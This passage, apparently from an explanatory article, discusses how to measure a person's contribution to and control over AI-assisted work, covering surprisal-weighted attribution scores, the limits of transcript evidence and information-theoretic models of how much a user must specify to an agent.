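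Adding codes to a text can raise its score because the score is an average over the parts of the text, weighted by how surprising each part is. Suppose an article has a surprisal of 400 and a score of 40%, and someone adds codes with a surprisal of 100 and a score of 95%. The codes make up a fifth of the total surprisal, so the overall score rises to 51%. The weights don't depend on importance, so an argument counts for less than a serial number if it is easier to predict. A polished human draft gained nothing from the codes because its score was already high.

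The second problem that Amin and colleagues identify is that a transcript doesn't show who wrote the prompt. A person may have worked out the ideas alone or pasted them from another model. If the true contribution could be either 60% or 0%, any method that uses only the transcript must be wrong by at least 30 percentage points in one of the two cases, so a better formula would not solve the problem. They recommend evidence about how the person produced the text, such as revision histories and authenticated logs.

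### Instructions to AI agents

Large studies of how people use AI still tend to describe control in words. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, sorts the human's role into five levels, from the AI handling the task alone to continuous human involvement.

Some theoretical work does count bits. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models a task as a series of decisions, each of which requires some information about what the person wants. The person has to supply only what the agent can't infer:

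$$H_{\text{spec}}=I(T)-M\approx\nu E$$

$I(T)$ is all the information the task requires about the person's intentions, $M$ is the part the agent can infer, $E$ is the size of the task, and $\nu$ is the proportion of it that is new. If a task involves 1,000 yes/no decisions and 5% of them are new, the person has to supply about 50 bits. Checking the result takes further effort, which also grows with the size of the task unless the person trusts the agent completely.

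*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent's goals. It measures the mutual information between what the designer wants and the reward the agent pursues. The agent can't learn more about the designer's wishes than the designer's message contains, so 20 yes/no answers convey at most 20 bits. The paper argues that making such an agent safe would require an impractically large number of bits.

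Both works measure how much a person needs to tell an agent, which is different from how much control the person has. An assistant that already knows someone's tastes may need one word to order the right dinner, while a poor assistant may need a page of instructions and still get it wrong. Under Douer and Meyer's measure, the user of an assistant that predicted every wish correctly would have a share of 0, even if the user could cancel any order.
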